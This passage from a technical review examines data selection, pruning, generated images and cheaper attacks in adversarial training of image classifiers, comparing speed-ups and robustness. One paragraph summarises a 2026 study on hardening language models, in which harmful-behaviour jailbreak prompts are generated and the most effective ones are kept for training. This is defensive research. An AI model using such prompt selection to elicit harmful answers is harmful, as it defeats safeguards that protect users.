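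The guidance made little difference. With one type of diffusion model, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 56.3% to 56.6% with 50,000 generated images, from 57.8% to 58.2% with 200,000, and from 59.9% to 60.0% with a million. Increasing the number of images helped far more. Ouyang and colleagues also got 57.8% from 200,000 unguided images, slightly more than Ghosh and colleagues got from 200,000 guided ones with the same network architecture. They trained for 400 epochs instead of 100 and averaged the network's weights over time, so the training recipe may matter as much as the choice of images.

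Their comparison of selection scores supports using attacked images to choose data for adversarial training. Keeping 50,000 generated images with large loss gradients gave 55.2% robust accuracy when the gradients came from the adversarial loss and 49.5% when they came from the ordinary loss. With a million images, the two scores gave almost the same result.

### What if the pseudo-labels are wrong?

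Pseudo-labels are likely to be least reliable near the boundary, where the *k*-means method concentrates its selection. A wrong label there could be harmful because adversarial training also teaches the network to give the wrong answer for every permitted change to the image. In *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2024) found that when the share of wrong pseudo-labels on CIFAR-100 rose from 30% to about 50%, clean accuracy fell by around 30% and robust accuracy by around 20%.

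Ghosh and colleagues do not correct or filter the labels. They mix in random images to prevent overfitting, which also limits how many doubtful labels enter the subset. Their main evidence that label errors do little harm comes from SVHN, where the extra images have true labels. With 10% of the pool, robust accuracy under PGD was 86.3% with either pseudo-labels or true labels. But SVHN is an easy dataset, and they could not repeat the test on the real CIFAR-10 pool because they had no true labels for it.

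They acknowledge that selection may fail if the labelling model is poor. When they used only 1% of CIFAR-10's labels, the labelling model's clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 78.8%, and the final network's robust accuracy under PGD fell from 58.2% to 39.8%. The loss of 99% of the labelled training images seems to have mattered more than worse pseudo-labels. With CLIP, a large pre-trained model, as the labelling model, clean accuracy stayed at 86.8%, yet the final robust accuracy still fell from 57.4% to 40.5%.

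A better remedy may be to soften uncertain labels. Wu and colleagues draw a class at random using the labelling model's predicted probabilities, then mix that label with those probabilities. If the model gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4 and the mix is half and half, the target for cat is 0.8 when the draw is cat and 0.3 when it is dog. The target averages 0.6 across draws, and no single wrong guess becomes a permanent label. They also keep updating the labelling model during adversarial training. With less than 0.1% of CIFAR-10's labels, their full method reached 90% of the robust accuracy that TRADES gets with all of them. Nobody appears to have combined it with boundary selection.

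Softer labels may also suit generated images that have no single correct class. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to create images that fool classifiers, steering generation towards a second class. When the steering was too strong, some images contained both classes and others changed class completely. A good labelling model can still correctly label the images that changed class, but no single label fits those that contain both.

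### Choosing generated data in 2026

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains image classifiers on images generated by a diffusion model and also aligns the classifiers' features with the diffusion model's internal features. This combination consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Selection had a much larger effect in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), which trains language models to resist prompts that elicit harmful answers. A text diffusion model generates 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, and the method keeps the 16 that make the target answer most likely. After adjusting for how readily each model complied with requests, training on these 16 gave 78% robustness, while training on the 16 least effective prompts gave 39%. Even one well-chosen prompt per behaviour gave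 46%. The best 16 probably have a smaller advantage over a random 16 than over the worst 16.

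## Do the reported savings hold up in a fair comparison?

Training on a selected subset saves roughly as much time as the published speed-ups indicate, but simpler methods save just as much. In the few comparisons available, training on all the data for fewer epochs, or with an attack that needs less computation, usually reduced robustness less than training on a subset did.

A fair test gives each method the same total computation, including the time spent choosing examples, and compares the robustness of the resulting networks. The full-data run needs a schedule designed for that total, and its result should come from its best epoch, since robust overfitting can otherwise make it look worse than it is. Both networks should be evaluated with AutoAttack. No study of data selection in adversarial training does all of this. Ghosh and colleagues came close. They used AutoAttack and compared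 selection with random subsets of the same size and with a full-data run stopped at the same epoch. With real images, the advantage of selection shrank to 0.2 points.

### What selection adds to the cost

Let *s* be the subset fraction, R the number of epochs between selections and *c* the cost of one selection, measured in epochs of full adversarial training. Suppose a run of E epochs begins with W warm-start epochs on all the data, and that scoring the examples beforehand costs as much as P full epochs. Its cost relative to full training is then about

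$$s+\frac{c}{R}+\frac{(1-s)W}{E}+\frac{P}{E}$$

With a ten-step attack, *c* should be about 0.94. Selection needs ten attack passes and a forward run for every image, and a training epoch needs eleven passes. (A forward run takes about a third as long as a full pass.)

For a 30% subset reselected every 20 epochs, training on the subset and reselecting it take 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 of the full training time, so training is 2.9 times faster instead of the ideal 3.3. A warm start of 30 epochs out of 100 adds another 0.21, about four times as much as the selections, and cuts the speed-up to 1.8.

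A prior scoring run can add very little time or cancel the saving. A hundred epochs of ordinary training add only 0.09 times the duration of a full adversarial training run, but a hundred epochs of adversarial training add 1 times that duration, which makes a single pruned run slower than training on everything. Score extrapolation is meant to avoid that extra time.

Dolatabadi and colleagues measured how the interval between selections affects training time, using half of CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet. Their CRAIG results fit the formula closely with *c* = 0.064 and no separate term for the warm start:

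| Epochs between selections | Measured speed-up | Measured relative time | Relative time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77× | 0.563 | 0.564 |
| 5 | 1.96× | 0.511 | 0.513 |
| 10 | 1.98× | 0.505 | 0.506 |

This value of *c* is about a fifteenth of the expected 0.94, mostly because these runs used a one-step attack for selection. One attack pass and one forward pass should take about 0.12 epochs.

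The rest probably comes from the epochs that these runs seem to skip after the warm start. If subset training takes up only the last 40% of the schedule, a 60-epoch run that reselects every epoch makes about 24 selections instead of 60. The measured overhead of 64 minutes, or 3.8 full epochs, is then 0.16 epochs per selection, which is close to 0.12 plus some time for the greedy search.

The skipped epochs also explain why the fit needs no warm-start term, because they save as much computation as the warm start adds. But they would mean that the subset run is itself shortened, from 60 epochs to 42.

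The SVHN experiments can be used to check the formula because their selection attack had ten steps. If the schedule is read the same way, selection in the ResNet-18 run took about 2.3 full epochs. This is consistent with two or three selections, since the formula predicts slightly under one epoch for each.

Experiments by Li and colleagues give separate estimates of *c*. Over 200 epochs on 30% of CIFAR-10, going from four selections to nine reduced Adv-GLISTER's speed-up from 3.15 to 2.93, which implies that *c* is about 0.95. For Adv-GRAD-MATCH, the speed-up fell from 2.83 to 2.75, so *c* is about 0.4. The extra selections were worthwhile for Adv-GLISTER, because they raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.4% to 42.4% and took about 2.4% of full training time.

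Selection overhead is therefore a minor problem for methods that reselect every 20 epochs, but a bigger one for methods that score every batch. Based on the number of passes, AGAT should be about three times faster than full training when it attacks 20% of the images, but Asante and colleagues measured a speed-up of only 1.16 times on CIFAR-10.

### Fewer epochs and fresh random subsets

The simplest way to halve the computation is to train on all the data for half as many epochs. A closely related method draws a new random subset every epoch. *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* (Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues, 2023) calls this method RS2 and tests it against 22 pruning methods in ordinary training.

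Training on a fixed 10% subset leaves the other 90% of the data unused. If each epoch instead draws a new random 10%, the chance that a given image is still unused after 100 epochs is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.003%. On ImageNet, RS2, which resamples this way, reached 66% accuracy with 10% of the data per epoch, 11 points above the next-best method and 3.5 points below full training. With 1% per epoch, it reached 47%, compared with 18% for the next-best method.

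RS2 has two versions. One draws each subset from the whole dataset. The other doesn't reuse an image until every image has been used, which is the same as training on all the data for fewer epochs. For example, 100 epochs that each use a tenth of the data add up to ten full passes through the dataset.

A shorter training run needs a learning rate that decays faster. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data per epoch, stopping a normal schedule early gave 83.9% accuracy. With the faster decay, RS2 reached 89.7% when it drew from the whole dataset each time and 91.7% when it set aside images it had already used. A full-data baseline that stops early without adjusting the learning rate can therefore make subset selection look much better than it is.

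Okanovic and colleagues prove that the second version of RS2 has the same convergence bound as full training after the same number of weight updates. The bound assumes that the loss has a smooth gradient and that the batch gradients are correct on average, but the loss need not be convex. They also bound the gap between training and test loss, and this bound grows with the number of updates. That growth is consistent with robust overfitting, although the theorem doesn't cover attacks.

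The RS2 experiments use ordinary training. But the second version of RS2 is equivalent to a shorter full-data run, so one of the half-length runs by Dolatabadi and colleagues in effect tests it under adversarial training. That run also had the faster learning-rate decay that RS2 requires, and its robust accuracy was almost seven points higher than that of a gradient-matched run with about the same amount of computation. This is a single comparison on one network, evaluated with PGD-50 instead of AutoAttack.

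Random selection has done worse in selective perturbation, where the selection rules of Ye and colleagues and of Asante and colleagues both clearly beat it. But both groups used weak training recipes, and neither gave random selection the extra time that the other method spent on scoring.

### What happens when selection time counts?

*Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the most thorough test of this question, though it covers ordinary, non-adversarial training. It compares 11 ways to choose a fixed subset, including CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH, under eight time budgets on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet. Within each budget, every method uses its best tested combination of subset size and training length.

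Methods that have to examine the whole dataset before training won at none of the 16 budgets. The winner was always a class-balanced random subset, repeated random sampling or training on all the data. Liu and Han had no reliable timings for CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH, so they counted the selection time for both as zero, and neither method won even then.

Herding, a 2009 method that chooses examples whose average features match the average of their class, was often the strongest selector. On a tenth of Tiny ImageNet, it was 3.9 points more accurate than random selection but took 2.65 times as long. Random selection would need about 14% of the data to match that accuracy, and the time herding spent on selection would be enough to train on 30%.

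On ImageNet, with about 18 GPU hours, training on the full dataset reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for a class-balanced random subset and 64.1% for herding. Choosing images for herding took almost five and a half of those hours.

Using a smaller subset barely reduces the selection time, because the method still has to examine every image. For herding, at least 95% of the selection time was the same whatever the subset size. Reusing the subset spreads the cost over several runs. The number of runs needed to break even is

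$$\frac{\text{cost of selection}}{\text{cost of a full run}-\text{cost of a subset run}}$$

If scoring takes as long as a full adversarial training run and the subset contains half the data, it takes 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 training runs on the subset to recover the scoring time. A random subset of the same size saves as much time per run and needs no scoring, so a selected subset is worth the extra time only if it produces a more accurate model.

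These results may not carry over fully to adversarial training, where the main training run takes more compute and scoring can take relatively little. Liu and Han's selectors often trained a network for 40 epochs before choosing images, a fifth of the length of their 200-epoch runs. If the main run used a ten-step attack, 40 epochs of ordinary training would add less than 2% to its compute. A method that scores attacked images would not have this advantage. Faster scoring would not have helped herding, which still lost at every budget when Liu and Han did not count the compute used for selection.

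They also corrected nine errors in DeepCore, a widely used library of selection methods. One error discarded the example weights that CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH depend on. Another reversed herding's selection rule, and fixing it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy with a 10% subset from 66.4% to 72.2%. Earlier comparisons that used this code may have underestimated all three methods.

### Cheaper attacks on every image

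Single-step attacks can also save the same amount of time, and they have improved considerably since early versions failed because of catastrophic overfitting. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty fast methods with the same networks, schedules and data. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the speed-up over multi-step PGD training in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
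|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% (1×) | 26.9% (1×) | 19.8% (1×) |
| LIET | 50.0% (2.7×) | 26.6% (3.0×) | 19.9% (2.5×) |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% (3.9×) | 26.2% (3.7×) | 18.7% (2.9×) |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% (3.6×) | 24.9% (3.4×) | 18.8% (3.5×) |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% (3.7×) | 21.4% (3.4×) | 16.3% (3.5×) |

N-FGSM starts each attack from random noise that can exceed the attack limit. LIET prevents catastrophic overfitting by removing label information during training, and FGSM-RS-CS is designed to make training converge more smoothly.

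Pan and Yao's LIET was 2.7 times faster than PGD on CIFAR-10 and lost half a point of robust accuracy. Li and colleagues trained on a gradient-matched 30% of the same data, which was three times faster but lost 6.9 points under the same test. Both groups trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, but they used different training objectives, and Pan and Yao also applied label smoothing and averaged the network's weights over training. Nobody appears to have tested whether those additions would help subset training as much.

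Without weight averaging, PGD training reached only 44.3% on CIFAR-10, six points lower than with it, in almost the same time. A subset method that used weight averaging could therefore beat a full-data baseline that didn't, even if its choice of images contributed nothing.

Some single-step training methods still give inconsistent results between runs. Across three CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was 5.3 points for FGSM with a random start and 25 points for ELLE, a method that tries to keep the loss close to linear around each image. The strongest methods were stable. For example, LIET's standard deviation was 0.15 points.

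Most of these methods also suit only attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, so the case for data selection is stronger with other attacks. Researchers can also combine the two approaches, as Dolatabadi and colleagues did with FGSM.

### Why PGD results can rank methods wrongly

PGD overestimates robustness by different amounts for different methods, so it can misrank them. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, LIET beat PGD training with weight averaging by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but lost to it by half a point under AutoAttack. The drop from PGD-50 to AutoAttack was 2.0 points for plain PGD training and 6.0 for LIET. On CIFAR-100, NuAT fell from 21.6% to 14.4%.

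The best-known case is GAIRAT, whose advantage under PGD disappeared when Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the network's class scores by ten inside the attack.

The larger scores help by changing the attack's gradient. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient pushes up each wrong class in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1.0, the closest wrong class 0.8 and the other eight classes 0.3 each. The probabilities are then so similar that the closest wrong class gets only 17% of the upward push, and the rest goes to classes that have little chance of overtaking the correct one. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the closest wrong class's share to 95%.

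A training method that brings the class scores closer together can therefore weaken PGD without making the network much harder to fool. GAIRAT shrinks the margins of easy images, so this probably explains at least part of its apparent robustness. One of AutoAttack's attacks uses a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a positive number, so shrinking the scores doesn't weaken it.

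The margin rule and AGAT beat full-batch training by just over two points, but differences in how much PGD overestimates each method's robustness could easily be larger than that.

### The results side by side

The table compares a main CIFAR-10 result for each approach with full training in the same study. Changes in robust accuracy are in percentage points. "Calculated" means the speed-up comes from counting passes or epochs.

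| Approach and study | Share kept or attacked | Speed-up | Change in robust accuracy | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD-MATCH with TRADES, Dolatabadi and colleagues | 50% kept | 1.9× | −2.7 | PGD-50 |
| GRAD-MATCH with PGD, Dolatabadi and colleagues | 50% kept | 2.0× | +3.8 | PGD-50 |
| Adv-GRAD-MATCH, Li and colleagues | 30% kept | 3.0× | −6.9 | AutoAttack |
| Highest and lowest loss removed, Kaufmann and colleagues | 40% kept | 1.9× | −19.3 | AutoAttack |
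| Hardest images removed late, Lee and colleagues | 80% kept for the last 20 of 110 epochs | 1.04× (calculated) | +1.6 | Adaptive AutoAttack |
| Dynamic uncertainty, Nieth and colleagues | 75% kept | 1.55×, excluding scoring | −1.6 | AutoAttack |
| EasyCore, Ramesh and colleagues | 20% kept | No full-data run | No full-data run | PGD-20 |
| Highest entropy, Losch and colleagues | 50% attacked | 1.8× (calculated) | −2.7 | AutoAttack |
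| Bullet-Train, tested by Li and colleagues | Attack steps vary by image | 2.2× | −1.1 | AutoAttack |
| Random-change filter, Gupta and Narayan | 30–40% attacked | 2.0× | −0.6 | Not stated |
| Highest loss, tested by Asante and colleagues | 20% used | 0.8× | −6.6 | PGD-50 |
| Margin rule, Ye and colleagues | 25% attacked | 1.3× | +2.2 | PGD-40 |
| AGAT, Asante and colleagues | 20% attacked | 1.2× | +2.4 | PGD-50 |
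| RCS without labels, Xu and colleagues | 20% kept | 3.3× | −2.0 | AutoAttack |
| *k*-means selection, Ghosh and colleagues | 20% of extra images kept | 1.9× | −0.8 | AutoAttack |
| No selection: half the epochs, Dolatabadi and colleagues | 100% | 2.0× (calculated) | +3.4 | PGD-50 |
| No selection: LIET, Pan and Yao | 100% | 2.7× | −0.5 | AutoAttack |

Removing the hardest images late in training was the only selection method that improved robust accuracy under a test stronger than PGD, and it saved less than 4% of training time. Every selection method that saved substantial time lost robustness under AutoAttack.

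Bullet-Train, RCS and *k*-means selection have the best results among the methods with substantial savings. RCS has the best case as a selection method of the three, because Bullet-Train keeps every image in training and *k*-means selection saves time mostly by stopping earlier.

### How large have the tests been?

Nieth and colleagues probably ran the largest selection experiment by number of images, choosing 1 million of 2 million artificial images the same size as those in CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues used ImageNet at that image size, and Gupta and Narayan also tested their filter on ImageNet. The largest networks in these studies are wide residual networks with tens of millions of weights, which is small by current standards.

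Adversarial training in general has had the same limitation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* describes the field as centred on models about the size of ResNet-50 and small, low-resolution datasets such as CIFAR-10. It introduces a strategy meant to make adversarial training computationally practical with giant models and web-scale data.

Savings measured on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to savings at ImageNet's scale. In Liu and Han's experiments with ordinary training, the fixed part of herding's selection time rose from about 4 minutes on CIFAR-10 to 5.4 hours on ImageNet. It took 83 times as long for 26 times as many images, though the images were also much larger. Selection time relative to the length of a training epoch also changed between datasets, so researchers would have to measure it again on each one.

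None of the studies in the table trained a vision-language model or a large language model. The closest language-model result is the 2026 experiment on choosing harmful prompts, which did not compare against random selection with the same amount of computation.

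## Does discarding data conflict with the extra data that robustness needs?

Discarding data conflicts with robustness when the dataset is small and images are discarded permanently. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 images, and adversarial training runs out of new ones long before it runs out of compute, so a fixed subset saves compute by giving up data, which is scarcer. The conflict mostly disappears with a pool of a million images, or when the subset changes often enough for the network to see most of the data.

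### Why robustness can need more examples

The worry goes back to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost all of its training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. It still correctly classified about 87% of clean test images, so only its robustness failed to carry over to new images.

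To find out whether a better algorithm could close this gap, they studied a simple model with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. An example has *d* coordinates, which play the part of pixel values:

$$x = y\,\theta+\sigma z$$

Here θ is an unknown vector of length √*d*, so a typical coordinate is about 1 or −1. The vector *z* is random noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The noise level σ can be as large as a small constant times *d*<sup>1/4</sup>, enough to swamp any single coordinate.

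One training example is still enough for high clean accuracy because, although each coordinate is unreliable, the errors mostly cancel when the coordinates are combined. The classifier uses *yx* as its weights and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. On a new example, θ contributes θ·θ = *d* to that sum, while the largest noise term is about σ²√*d*. If σ is half of *d*<sup>1/4</sup>, this noise is about a quarter of θ's contribution.

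Under attack, the errors no longer cancel, because an attacker who can shift each coordinate by ε can lower the sum by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. After one example, each weight is mostly noise of size σ, so the attack removes about εσ*d*, which exceeds the signal once ε is above 1/σ. Averaging *n* examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√*n*. The attack therefore stays weaker than the signal only if *n* is more than about ε²σ², which grows like √*d* because σ² does.

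Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√*d* examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy if ε is at most 1/4. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, any algorithm produces a classifier that gets about half of the attacked examples wrong.

The proof of this lower bound starts from the best estimate of θ that the training data allow, which is the average of *yx*, shrunk towards zero. Given the training data, new examples of class +1 are centred on this estimate and those of class −1 on its negative. If no coordinate of the estimate is larger than ε, an attacker can subtract the estimate from every +1 example and add it to every −1 example. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attacker doesn't need access to the classifier. The logarithm appears because the largest of the *d*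 coordinates has to be below ε.

### The scale for a CIFAR-10 image

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55. The data requirement also depends on ε and on the constants, so robustness does not necessarily take 55 times as much data. The table gives approximate figures for one case, in which every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1 and σ = 4.8. The figures vary somewhat with the examples drawn.

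| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 52% | 1% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A classifier that needs one example for 99% clean accuracy needs about five to resist the smaller attack and 14 to resist the larger one. The expression ε²√*d* approximates these numbers well, giving 3.5 and 13.9.

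The proven constants are much looser. At ε = 0.25, the upper bound is 222 examples, and it assumes far less noise than the table does. The lower bound is well under one example, so it rules out nothing at this dimension. After one example, a typical coordinate of the estimate is about 0.2, but the largest of the 3,072 is about 0.75, which is too large for the attack in the proof to cancel. The theorem establishes how the number of examples required grows with dimension, but it provides little information about that number for CIFAR-10. An ε of 0.25 also does not correspond to any number of brightness steps, because the two classes in this model differ by 2 in every coordinate, and no two classes of photographs differ like that.

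### The distribution matters too

How many more examples robust learning needs than clean learning depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class pattern slightly more than half the time. With 3,072 coordinates and a match rate of two-thirds, one example is enough to learn a classifier that is accurate on clean data. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes any attack that changes each coordinate by less than 1. For example, if the attacker moves a coordinate from 1 to 0.1, rounding moves it back to 1. One example is therefore enough for robust accuracy as well.

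MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so they resemble this model. Adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed to become robust. The same layer made no clear difference on CIFAR-10. This may be one reason pruning results on MNIST, such as those of Kaufmann and colleagues, have not carried over to CIFAR-10.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues also trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which is equivalent to random static pruning. They tested robustness with PGD-20 and, for each subset size, took the best result across several training attacks and network sizes. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off while robust accuracy was still rising. So a subset that seems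 large enough for clean accuracy can still be too small for robustness.

In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness and found the same general pattern. They also found that most of the theory relies on simple artificial distributions and most of the experiments use images.

### Unlabelled images

If robustness needs more data, adding images should help. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, by Carmon and colleagues, extends the theory above to unlabelled images. Training needs only enough labelled examples for reasonable clean accuracy, because pseudo-labelled ones can supply the rest of the data that robustness requires.

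On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to TRADES training raised robust accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. The first 100,000 images gave roughly half the gain. On SVHN, adding 531,000 images without their labels raised robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using the true labels gave only 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

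The extra SVHN images are easier than the 73,000 in the core training set, yet adding them produced a gain of almost 11 points. This is evidence against the idea that easy images are redundant and safe to discard.

Extra images help only if they resemble the task's own images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a gain of 1.8 points from increasing the extra images from 200,000 to 500,000, using a classifier to pick the ones closest to CIFAR-10's classes. An earlier group got worse results with 500,000 than with 200,000, probably because more of its images belonged to none of the ten classes.

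Discarding irrelevant images doesn't conflict with robustness's need for extra data. In Carmon and colleagues' model, if only half of the unlabelled images are relevant, self-training needs twice as many relevant images as it would if all were relevant, and so four times as many images in total. A filter that could recognise the irrelevant half would remove the need for the extra relevant images.

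### More distinct images, with the same number of attacks

Adding data usually means training for longer too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) separated them by changing only the number of generated images available. They trained WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, so every run attacked about 20 million images, counting repeats. In runs with generated images, those images made up 70% of each epoch. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255.

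| Generated images available | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch (%) | Robust accuracy, last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5 | 64.5 |

With the same number of attacks, adding generated images raised the best robust accuracy by ten points. Robust overfitting, which lowered robust accuracy by nine points without these images, disappeared once there were 500,000 of them. Clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 91.2%.

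Returns fell quickly after the first million. In 400 epochs the network draws about 14 million generated images, so it can't see most of a 50-million pool anyway. Longer training is needed to benefit from a pool that large. In a separate set of runs with larger batches, Wang and colleagues varied the number of epochs:

| Generated images available | Epochs | Attacked images, counting repeats | Best robust accuracy (%) |
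|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 million | 54.6 |
| None | 800 | 40 million | 53.1 |
| 20 million | 400 | 20 million | 63.7 |
| 20 million | 800 | 40 million | 65.7 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 120 million | 67.3 |

On the original data alone, doubling the number of attacks did not improve robust accuracy. With 20 million generated images, doubling the attacks added two points, and using six times as many added 3.6. A wider and deeper network trained on 50 million generated images reached 70.7%.

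These gains do not follow directly from the sample-size theorems. The diffusion model that produced the CIFAR-10 images was itself trained only on CIFAR-10, so the generated images add no new observations. The lower bound of Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues applies to any algorithm, including one that trains a diffusion model and then a classifier. The diffusion model probably helps because its design contains useful assumptions about what images look like. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues suggested that this kind of prior knowledge could get around their bound. The gains also mean that CIFAR-10's original images still contained information that ordinary adversarial training had not extracted.

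### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness improves with much larger amounts of data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss under attack with

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E$$

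Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A is a constant, while B and E depend on how closely the generated images match real ones. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training images.

The small exponent on D means each additional image adds less than the one before. Halving the number of images raises the middle term by 17%, whatever the starting point. For their best image generator, the fitted formula implies that cutting 10 million images to 5 million would lower robust accuracy by about 2.4 points, and cutting 100 million to 50 million would lower it by about 1.4. Halving the middle term takes about 20 times as many images.

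These experiments used nearly every image only once, so D counts both the distinct images and the attacks, and we can't tell from the formula alone which matters. The runs of Wang and colleagues suggest that both do, and that extra attacks are worthwhile only when there are new images to attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the fitted laws to choose network and dataset sizes, and reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with 500 million training images, of which 300 million were distinct. Another network reached 71.7% after a single pass through 300 million generated images, without any of CIFAR-10's own images. In such a run, almost every attack is on an image the network has never seen, whereas training on a small subset for many epochs attacks the same images repeatedly.

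The value of more data depends on image quality. According to the fitted laws, most additional computation should go into a larger network when the generated images are very poor, but the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. Wang and colleagues found that a million images from a rushed generation process gave 57.8% robust accuracy, compared with 63.4% for a million of normal quality.

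The laws also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, because some attacks change what an image shows. The research team judged that 727 of the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network had lost any clear sign of the labelled class. These judgments came from only three team members and GPT-4. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can produce such images too. If so, some "hard" training images may teach the network a wrong label once attacked, which would be a good reason to drop them or attack them less.

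### When more data makes a robust model worse

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, describe cases in which more training data worsens an adversarially trained classifier's performance on clean data. They do not claim that more data reduces robustness.

They use a two-class model with Gaussian noise, like the one above, and a linear classifier whose weights have a fixed maximum size. The effect of more data depends on how the attack compares with the class means:

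- **Weak attack:** Clean loss falls steadily as the training set grows.
- **Medium attack:** Clean loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again. The rising stretch gets longer as the attack approaches the size of the class mean.
- **Strong attack:** When the attack is at least as large as the class mean in every coordinate, clean loss eventually rises with every further example.

A single pixel illustrates the result for strong attacks. Suppose its class mean is 1, its noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the attack can shift it by 1.2. Adversarial training uses the pixel only if the training-set average of its value times the label exceeds 1.2 in absolute value. With four examples, the average exceeds 1.2 by chance about 42% of the time, and the classifier then uses the pixel, which helps on clean data. This happens 16% of the time with 100 examples and only 2% with 400. With more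 data, the classifier more reliably ignores the pixel, which is correct for robustness because an attacker could reverse the pixel's meaning, but it reduces performance on clean data.

The same calculation does not reproduce the temporary rise in clean loss claimed for the medium case. When the attack is smaller than the class mean, each added example raises the chance of using the pixel correctly and lowers the chance of using it the wrong way round. Clean loss should then fall steadily, so the claim deserves some caution.

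Min and colleagues prove a similar result for strong attacks in a second artificial model, which counts errors directly. Neither model gives much reason to prune CIFAR-10. In experiments by Wang and colleagues at ε = 8/255, training on more distinct images improved both clean and robust accuracy, as the theory predicts for a weak attack.

### Distinct images, attacks and the mix

Using less data can change the number of distinct images the network sees, the number of attacks that training computes, and the mix of easy and hard images. Studies of pruning often treat these as a single change. The table compares ways of training on CIFAR-10 that compute half as many attacks as a standard 100-epoch run.

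| Training plan | Distinct images seen | Attacked images, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| All images, 100 epochs | 50,000 | 5 million |
| All images, 50 epochs | 50,000 | 2.5 million |
| A new random half every epoch, 100 epochs | 50,000 | 2.5 million |
| A new random half every 20 epochs, 100 epochs | about 48,400 | 2.5 million |
| One fixed half, 100 epochs | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| One fixed half attacked, the rest clean, 100 epochs | 50,000, of which 25,000 attacked | 2.5 million |

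All five cheaper plans save the same number of attacks, but only the plan with a fixed half and no clean images loses half of the data. Dynamic selection can therefore avoid most of the conflict, though it does so less well with small subsets. Five random draws of 10% cover only 41% of the images, and a selection rule that repeatedly favours the same images covers fewer. A warm start on all the data ensures that the network trains on every image at least early on.

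For CIFAR-10 without extra data, the results of Wang and colleagues indicate that it is better to cut attacks than images. Their network reached its best robust accuracy at epoch 91 of 400, so more than three-quarters of the attacks were wasted, while distinct images were in short supply. Stopping early removes only the surplus attacks, whereas static pruning removes images. This may explain why training on a fixed random half of a 50,000-image set lost about nine points in the experiments of Nieth and colleagues.

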